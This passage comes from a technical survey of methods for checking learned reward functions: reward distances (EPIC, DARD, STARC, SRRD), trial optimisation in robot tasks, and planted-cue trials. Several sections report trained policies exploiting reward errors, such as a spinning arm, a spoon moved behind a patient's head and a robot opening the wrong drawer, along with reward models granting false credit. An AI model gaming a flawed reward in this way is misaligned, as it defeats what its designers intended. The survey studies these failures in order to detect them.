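| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
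| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separated the two learned rewards that worked from the two that failed, both of which were trained with AIRL, and it ranked all four in the same order under every coverage distribution tested. AIRL trains a policy alongside its reward, and those policies scored well (−5.4 and −5.1), but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. The AIRL rewards were apparently adequate for the transitions their own policies made and poor elsewhere.

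Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The random and expert policies rarely reach that spot, so with coverage from either one, Mirage's distance from the true reward is smaller than that of any learned reward. The mixture of the two policies does reach it, because expert actions lead around the wall and random actions then lead away from the expert's path, and the distance rises to 0.40. EPIC's result also reversed with coverage in a robot study that involved no deliberately deceptive reward.

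Gleave and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which compares the total reward of whole runs. But if runs start in different states, shaping adds a different amount to each total. In a task where a point moves along a line, this method put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, while EPIC correctly put them less than 0.001 apart.

### Transitions that cannot occur

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it asks for the reward of moving between any two states. In a house, this includes a robot teleporting from the kitchen to the bedroom. A hand-written formula may handle that sensibly, but a neural network has never seen such a transition and its output there may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this problem. It changes the canonical form to

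C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A model of the environment now supplies the next states, where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is one that can follow s′. The potentials cancel as before. The move from S′ to S″ in the last term can still be impossible, since S″ was chosen to follow s′, but the two states are close together.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving obstacles, and in Reacher, the task with the two-jointed arm. The table gives results for coverage from a random policy. One reward is a shaped version of the true reward for possible transitions and pure noise for impossible ones.

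| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible moves | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to reward values | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Fitted to preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible moves | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
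| Reacher | Fitted to reward values | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Fitted to preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance from the true reward was nearly as large for learned rewards as for unrelated ones, although policies trained on the learned rewards did well. In Reacher, the distance was slightly smaller for the reward that failed than for the one that worked. These misleading distances were largely due to impossible transitions. When Wulfe and colleagues trained a reward on the kind of randomly recombined transitions EPIC requires, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01 in Bouncing Balls and 0.03 in Reacher.

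DARD ranked the Reacher rewards correctly, but two rewards with scores of 82 and 33 differed by only about 0.01 in DARD distance, so the distances would have been little help in predicting how large the gap in scores was. DARD also assumes that the environment works the same way in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues advise against using it where neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is the distance to a goal. The comparison then depends mostly on noise in the learned reward.

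### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues defined a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) for one fixed environment. A STARC distance canonicalises each reward, normalises the canonical form by dividing it by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. EPIC has nearly the same structure, since it equals half the L2 distance between the two normalised canonical forms.

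The main difference is in the canonical form. One choice, Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the average total reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random, and S′ is a next state that action a can produce. The result measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow the policy from the start. VAL removes shaping, as the other canonical forms do, and also removes differences in how rewards with the same average are distributed across an action's possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both rooms is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, because no policy can affect which room the action leads to. EPIC and DARD can treat these reward functions as different.

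Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d limits worst-case regret from both sides. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average totals under two rewards, and suppose the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) · d

U is a constant for the environment. There is also a positive constant L such that, for at least one such pair of policies, the loss is at least L · (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) · d. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but people can estimate the distances in continuous environments too.

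EPIC has no guarantee of this form. Its bound on the loss scales with the overall size of the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies score almost the same. A policy could then score nearly as badly as the worst policy and still satisfy the bound.

The lower bound is compatible with Gleave and colleagues' point that no distance can put a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments, because a STARC distance depends on the environment. In their example, the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so every policy earns the same and regret is always zero. The STARC distance for that environment is also zero, since neither reward ranks any policy above another there.

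In these bounds, "worst-case" refers to the most harmful switch between two options that the reward favours. In the square, fully optimising 0.2x + 0.8z loses no ground-truth reward. But the same reward prefers x = −1, z = −0.4 to x = 1, z = −1, and switching from the second option to the first loses 2, the entire range of the ground-truth reward. The lower bound guarantees only that some such harmful switch exists. A reward can therefore have a large STARC distance from the ground truth and still be harmless when fully optimised, though partial optimisation may do damage.

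Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured regret between optimal policies for 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the VAL form, so EPIC accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in regret and STARC for about 73 per cent. Measuring size by adding up absolute differences instead of squaring them raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while an unsuitable measure of size lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. None of the rewards were learned, so the experiment doesn't show how often these distances expose the errors that training produces.

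Estimated distances in larger environments can be far off but still rank rewards usefully. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the ground truth with four other rewards on a scale where unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart and opposites are 2 apart. A shaped copy of the ground truth should have been at 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. A reward with a less valuable second target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the exact opposite of the ground truth at 1.71. This is the expected order. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise, which always counts as positive when absolute differences are added up, but this doesn't explain why the opposite reward came out below 2. Random errors that weaken the apparent relationship between two rewards would explain both the inflated values and the low one, because they pull every estimate towards 1.41.

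### When most transitions are missing

All these distances need reward values for many transitions, and a tester may have only a modest set of recordings. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates the problem with a 10 × 10 grid. The grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If EPIC's averages are missing most of their terms, the shaping potentials no longer cancel. In a simulation with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues added random shaping to a constant reward and calculated one canonical value, which should always be the same. Its standard deviation was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

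Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance or SRRD, uses states that actually follow one another in the sample. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₃ is any starting state in the sample, S₄ follows S₃, S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but their potentials no longer cancel by themselves because the next states have different distributions. The other four terms remove the leftover potentials. If the sample includes nearly all transitions between states that follow each other, the worst-case leftover shaping, relative to the size of the canonical reward, is one third as large as EPIC's and half as large as DARD's.

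On 20 × 20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy. SRRD approached the correct distance of 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison that made no correction for shaping. A measure that gave every pair of rewards a distance of 0 would have passed this test, so the second experiment, which required telling rewards apart, matters. It used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, in seven settings that included StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, it identified the agent correctly 76.5 per cent of the time, against 67.4 for EPIC and 69.5 for DARD.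 The experiment tested whether a distance can identify an agent by its reward, which is a different task from recognising a wrong objective.

Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test STARC, which they think requires too much computation. Estimating the value function V for a large environment means training another network, and direct comparison was meant to avoid such training.

### From a small distance to a safe reward

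A small distance shows that a learned reward is safe to optimise only if the reference reward expresses what the designers want, and designers seldom have such a reference outside test settings. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distances for datasets that already contain ground-truth rewards. Where people have only compared outputs in pairs, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a meaningful numerical ground truth exists beyond the order that the comparisons establish.

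Even a published benchmark's reward may be a poor reference. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which language models write reward functions as code and revise them after seeing the trained policies. On tasks where a simulated humanoid should walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards. A learned reward at distance 0 from that reference would encourage the same behaviour.

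Gleave and colleagues suggest two approaches for cases without a ground-truth reward. The first is to build a proxy reward from a large set of human data and measure distances to it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But confirming the 0.05 requires some access to the true reward. The second is to learn rewards using several methods or datasets and see which ones cluster together. They reason that a result many methods reach is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence, however, if all the datasets contain the same misleading correlation, since every method may learn it.

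Disagreement between learned rewards is more informative. Suppose two training runs on the same data produce 0.8x + 0.2z and 0.2x + 0.8z. Both fit the data perfectly, but they are 0.51 apart when x and z are independent. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them must be 0.25 or more from the true reward. A tester can establish this without a reference reward, but can't tell which of the two is worse.

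It is also possible to use people's preferences directly as the reference. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, compares how a person and a reward rank the same pairs of trajectories. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X₀ is the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. With 90 agreements, 10 disagreements and no ties, the coefficient is 0.8. Computing it doesn't require numerical ground truth, but it has the same problem with coverage, because in the two-feature example every weighting scores 1 on pairs where z = x.

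The argument also needs a coverage distribution that includes what the optimised policy will do, but the tester doesn't know that before training the policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how uninformative EPIC can be with narrow coverage, in this case transitions from competent policies only. Machine-written rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were (0.2 to 0.3 against 0.65 on ten robot-arm tasks), but among the machine-written rewards, closeness to the reference didn't predict the benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on a set of simpler control tasks. Coverage may not be the only reason, because the benchmark scores measured success or physical performance, not the reference reward itself. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) had a more encouraging result with rewards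 that vision-language models compute from images. Fine-tuning brought these rewards closer to the true reward by EPIC distance, and policies trained on them also learned faster.

Finally, the calculation has to use the right dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. DARD and STARC measure distance for a particular environment, so if the floor is more slippery in deployment, as with Path and Cliff, the tester has to calculate the distance again. EPIC allows for any change in dynamics, but only because it evaluates the learned reward on transitions where the reward's values may be meaningless.

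### What a distance leaves out

A distance measures how far a reward is from the true one but doesn't identify the feature responsible. If z and the background brightness b are each independent of x, and all three have the same variance, then 0.2x + 0.8z and 0.2x + 0.8b are both 0.62 from the true reward, but they need different repairs.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learned separate rewards from demonstrations of different strategies in Reacher, where the arm can reach the same point in different configurations. Each learned reward was a large EPIC distance from the true reward. The true reward depends on how close the fingertip is to the target, but each learned reward also penalised the configurations that its demonstrators had not used. Taking the highest of the separate rewards at each point lowered the distance.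 The EPIC distance alone could equally have reflected a wrong target or noise, so the explanation came from knowing how the researchers had divided the demonstrations.

A tester who already suspects a feature can check it by changing the coverage. If the distance rises from 0 to 0.62 when the tester lets z vary freely and changes nothing else about the coverage, the increase must be due to z.

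## Training a policy on the learned reward and examining the result

A reward distance is useful only to the extent that the tester correctly guesses which situations an optimised policy will reach. Trial optimisation avoids this guess by training a policy on the learned reward, usually in a simulator, and examining what the policy does. Because training searches for whatever raises the reward, this can expose a dependence on a feature nobody thought to list. But it requires at least one full training run, and both good and bad results can mislead.

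### Two ways to misread a trial

Gleave and colleagues, who call this the rollout method, point out that a good reward can look bad if training fails. The policy then behaves poorly because the optimiser did not find a policy that earns high reward.

A bad reward can also look good in a trial if the environment never exposes its flaw. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A is unreachable in deployment, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three. With true values of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, the regret is 0 in the trial and 0.9 in deployment. The reward 0.2x + 0.8z likewise passes a trial in the square but fails on the disc. A tester can reduce this risk by repeating the trial in altered environments, especially ones without the option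 the policy chose in the original trial.

### Three robot tasks with accurate rewards

Tien and colleagues combined trial optimisation with several other diagnostics on the same rewards. The tasks were Reacher (the two-jointed arm), feeding and itch scratching. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the ground-truth reward and mixed in random actions at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, which gave 324 runs of varying quality. They compared every run with every other and labelled the resulting 52,326 preference pairs using the ground-truth reward. The learned reward's inputs included all the features needed to reproduce the ground-truth reward. They tested the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained policies on it for a million steps, with three random seeds.

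| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on true reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.83 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 45.0 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.99 | 0.60 | 124.0 | 277.2 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.97 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 16.6 |

The last two columns rule out failed training as the main explanation. If the optimiser had missed a better solution, such as the policy trained on the true reward, that policy would score higher under the learned reward. Instead, the policies that did badly scored highest under the learned reward.

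HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, shows the opposite pattern. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191. The second policy also succeeded less often (0.33 against 0.86), but here the problem was the optimiser, which failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour. Outside a test setting nobody has a policy trained on the true reward, but a tester could use a good demonstration for the comparison instead.

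The trained policies also revealed errors in the learned rewards. In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the data, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. A slope of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the reward at a speed of 1 but 2.5 at a speed of 50, and spinning took the arm to speeds absent from the training data. In feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head, because the reward used the signed distance to the mouth. In itch scratching, the reward gave too much weight to the commands for two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

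### Distractors, missing features and label noise

Tien and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Reacher's true reward depends only on the fingertip's position relative to the target and the force applied at the joints. The learned reward also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all these distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the main error involved the signed distance.

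Hiding relevant features did more damage. Without information about the food, the learned feeding reward produced a policy that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4 per cent instead of 97 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information, so the reward model needed it but the policy did not. For itch scratching, more data, a larger network and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a working policy. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the reward a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

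The label-noise experiments used four kinds of simulated rater: one who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one who gives less weight to the early part of a run, one who skips pairs in which both runs are poor, and one who gets 10 per cent of labels wrong. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The first rater mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. The reward trained on those labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but it produced a far worse policy. Across these experiments, some rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy gave worse policies than rewards with 98.5 per cent.

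### What the other diagnostics would have revealed beforehand

Test accuracy would not have revealed the problems with these rewards. The EPIC distance, which ignores scaling and shaping, gave mixed results when Tien and colleagues calculated it separately on the data used to learn the reward and on the data that policies reached during optimisation.

| Learned reward | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on data reached by optimisation |
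|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All relevant features present | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food features missing | 0.684 | 0.699 |

Before training a policy, a tester has only the first column of distances, where the reward learned from noisy labels looks better than the one learned from perfect labels, and the larger network looks better than the smaller one. Both rankings reverse on the data that optimisation reached. The missing food features, by contrast, would have been obvious before training.

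Gradient maps, which show how fast the reward changes with each input, helped explain the failures, but the researchers drew them from runs of the trained policies. In Reacher, the gradient for joint speed was small but mattered because the spinning policy's speeds varied so widely. A tester with only the original recordings would not have known about that variation. In the feeding task, the gradient for the spoon's position was nearly constant, when it should have changed sign behind the patient's head. A map drawn from the original recordings would barely have shown this error.

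Changing one feature at a time could have exposed both errors before training, if the tester had chosen extreme values such as a very high joint speed or a spoon behind the head. To choose them, the tester would have to guess which values the optimised policy would reach. Tien and colleagues also estimated how different the trained policy's data were from the reward's training data. For feeding, the estimate was 4.7 with the standard reward, 13.2 with noisy labels and 45.7 with the food features missing. A high estimate is a useful warning sign, but calculating it requires a trained policy.

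Two attempts to use this information to improve the policy failed. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for leaving the training data, the policies exploited errors in the penalty as well, and performance got worse. In a second experiment, which they describe as preliminary, they repeatedly sampled runs from the latest policy, labelled them, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the policy was still poor.

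### Why low error on the data is not enough

The mathematics supports these results. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, cite a 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues for the general result that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version for rewards learned from preferences. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ*, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights θ̂ that best fit n comparisons then satisfy

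‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features and C is a constant. The subscript Σ means that an error in any direction counts in proportion to how much the compared options differed in that direction. This weighted error shrinks as data accumulate, but errors in directions that the data rarely cover hardly count toward it.

A policy that picks the option with the highest learned reward can go wrong in those directions. Zhu and colleagues show that, in some problems, such a policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1.

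For example, suppose people compare answers A and B 999 times and compare C with A only once. A is the best answer, and its true reward is 1 higher than C's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer C in that single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If they do, the best fit gives C the highest reward the fitting procedure allows, and the policy picks C. The expected regret is about 0.27, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it. Prediction error on the data stays low because only one of the 1,000 original comparisons includes C.

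Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic policy avoids this failure if the data meet a coverage condition. The policy marks down options that are rare in the data, and its regret shrinks at the same rate as the error in the formula. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees for using the best-fitting preference model without pessimism, also if the data cover the relevant policies well enough. Both sets of guarantees depend on coverage as well as on the number of comparisons.

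*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same process for chatbots. A reward model can be accurate on average, but optimisation concentrates on answers that the model overrates, some of which may be absent from the preference data. One partial remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the recorded answers that the current policy is likely to produce, though this can't provide evidence about answers that nobody recorded. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this method improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

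Held-out accuracy is still useful. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to grade videos of simulated robot runs from 1 to 5, and used versions from several stages of its training as rewards for policies. Across three tasks, more accurate graders produced policies that succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83. The graders ranged from an untrained base model to a finished one, so accuracy could separate plainly bad rewards from good ones, whereas Tien and colleagues compared rewards that were already very accurate. Success rates also don't show how the policies failed.

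### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

Luo and colleagues show how much that omission can hide. They studied reward models that use video to assess whether a robot followed an instruction. In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The simulator labeled each run as a success, a wrong-object failure (the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task) or some other failure. The reward models never received these labels.

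The researchers trained the same policy on several rewards. Robometer, a published reward model, takes eight frames and returns a probability of success. RoboReward-8B is the finished model from Lee and colleagues. As a control, the researchers also trained the policy on the simulator's own measure of task completion. Each training run used 5,040 episodes, and each evaluation used 512 fixed starting conditions. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The first two numeric columns show changes from these rates, in percentage points. The last two show results on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per row.

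| Reward used in training | Success, change | Wrong drawer, change | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 0 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| Robometer on re-rendered video | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the initial policy's runs, Robometer scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The usual accuracy check, which compares successes with all failures, gave 85 per cent, because wrong-drawer runs made up only about a sixth of the failures and Robometer easily recognised most of the others. A tester who recorded only success would also have missed the problem and concluded that Robometer worked.

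When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

The explanation uses a standard formula. If training maximises reward but penalises departures from the initial policy π₀, the best possible policy gives each run τ a probability proportional to

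π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a type of run becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. After training, the measured figures were 27 and 25 per cent, and failures that had accomplished little became less common.

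Stronger optimisation can instead lower the success rate. If wrong-object failures have the highest scores, the policy eventually replaces successes with them. Luo and colleagues observed this in a second set of experiments, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise.

### Predicting the failure before training

Since the formula needs only runs of the initial policy, it provides a check that a tester can make before any training:

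1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the runs with the learned reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they could replace.

If the learned reward gives wrong-object failures higher scores than the runs they would replace, training will probably make those failures more common. In the drawer task they could replace any other run, so their scores were compared with the average over all runs.

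In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack mostly took the place of a correct one. This task therefore required a different comparison, between the rewards for wrong and correct stacks. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the results for three arrangements of the cubes. They expected trouble in only one, where the reward averaged 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent of runs in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

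The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled runs, while training one policy takes 5,040. Across the drawer experiments with the restricted policy, the gap between the wrong-object score and the average correlated at 0.80 with the later change in wrong-object failures. The reward's ability to separate successes from wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

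The evidence covers two tasks. The check works only for failures that someone has named, so an unexpected kind of failure would go unnoticed among the "other" runs, even if the reward scored it highly. Trial optimisation can still reveal such a failure if someone watches the resulting policy.

The re-rendered reward in the table is a fix based on the same explanation. After each simulated run, the researchers moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, re-rendered the video and had Robometer score it. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

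### Testing video rewards on real failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three video-based robot reward models with human evaluators, without training a policy on the rewards. The models ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In one video, a robot lifting a lid knocked the lid into a bowl the robot had been told to avoid, yet all three models' scores kept rising.

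Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built a larger test from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally and nobody staged them. Annotators marked which parts of the task were complete at each moment and whether the camera showed enough to judge. Four groups of videos separate real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

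- motion without its effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper
- a competent action that breaks the instruction, such as putting an object in the wrong basket
- a result that the robot achieves and then loses
- a view that hides the decisive moment

The study covered 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models. The best were good at judging whole runs. Within each task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. The study also measured false credit, the share of failed runs whose final score reached the median for completed runs of the same task. Across 34 failed runs from the first two groups, false credit was 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 per cent for Robometer, but 50 per cent and 72 per cent for the specialised models VLAC-Cut and VLAC-8B.

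Robometer's low rate of false credit is consistent with the drawer experiment. A policy can exploit the reward if just one common failure scores highly, and the overall rate of false credit across many tasks can still be low.

Judging progress moment by moment was much harder. True progress fell at 1,702 of the 17,381 scored steps. About half of these falls marked the end of a failed attempt, and 704 followed a drop or a failed release. General-purpose models detected falls after drops and failed releases at well above their overall rate of reporting falls, but they barely exceeded that rate for the 54 falls that followed a placement in the wrong location. Robometer did better on wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of them.

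The models could also wrongly score a completed action as progress. There were 922 steps where the robot completed an action without advancing the task. Three of the strongest general-purpose models scored these steps as progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often than steps where the robot completed nothing. In another run, a robot returning books to a shelf knocked the shelf over. Scores from five of the nine plotted models fell almost to zero, while scores from two ended higher than before.

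*FailBench* (2026) appears to disagree about which failures are hard to detect. It reports that models that detect success mostly caught wrong objects and mostly missed slips, empty grasps and misplaced releases, though this was an impression from reading samples of their errors, not a count. The difference may partly come from how the instruction identifies the object. A wrong colour is visible in a single frame, whereas "the middle drawer" requires the model to compare the drawers' positions. In the stacking task, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot had stacked when the decoy was blue than when it was nearly the same red as the target.

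A common test of these models, which measures whether their scores rise over time in videos of successful runs, would have missed most of these errors. Liang and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect result by reporting the elapsed time and ignoring the video. RoboReward scored 0.81 out of 1 on this test but was the worst specialised model at detecting lost progress.

The hidden-view videos show how the scores depend on the camera. Reducing the visible evidence lowered the accuracy of 24 of the 26 evaluators that used a single camera. In one successful run, the robot placed an object outside the view of its wrist camera, and most of the plotted models scored the run far lower from that camera than from the front. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When general-purpose models compared two frames from these videos, six of the seven still reported progress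 at 55 to 99 per cent of the steps, partly because the prompt forced them to choose between progress and regress. When the same models received the whole video and could leave a score unchanged, they mostly left it unchanged.

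## Trials with planted cues

When a tester finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is sound or the method missed the fault. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the model has a fault, so researchers measure a method's reliability on models whose faults they created themselves. They train one model to rely on a chosen spurious feature, called a planted cue, and train another without it. They then check whether the method, or a person using it, can tell which model has the fault.

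### Hits, misses and false alarms

A method scores a hit when it flags a model that relies on the cue, and a miss when it passes such a model. Its hit rate is the share of reliant models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A trial has to report both rates, because a method that flags every model has a perfect hit rate.

The value of a warning also depends on how common reliance on the cue is. Suppose 10 models in 100 rely on a cue, and a method has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It would flag 8 of the 10 models that rely on the cue and 18 of the 90 that don't, so only about 31 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

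Checking for a suspected cue is much easier than discovering an unknown one. A tester who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag can choose images with the tag and see how the classifier handles them, but without that suspicion, the tester may never look at such an image.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues compared the two situations directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used image classifiers for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and naming a dog's breed. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

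To certify that a model relied on the cue, they took images without it that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and calculated

score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the cue's class

The score measures, by intervention, how much a model's output depends on a cue. A model counted as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Models with intermediate scores belonged to neither group, so the trial doesn't show how well the methods detect moderate reliance.

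Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation, the first being four versions of gradient maps. The second, TCAV, fits a probe to example images of a concept the tester names, then measures how the class score changes along the probe's direction. The third ranks the training images by their influence on the model's result for a given image.

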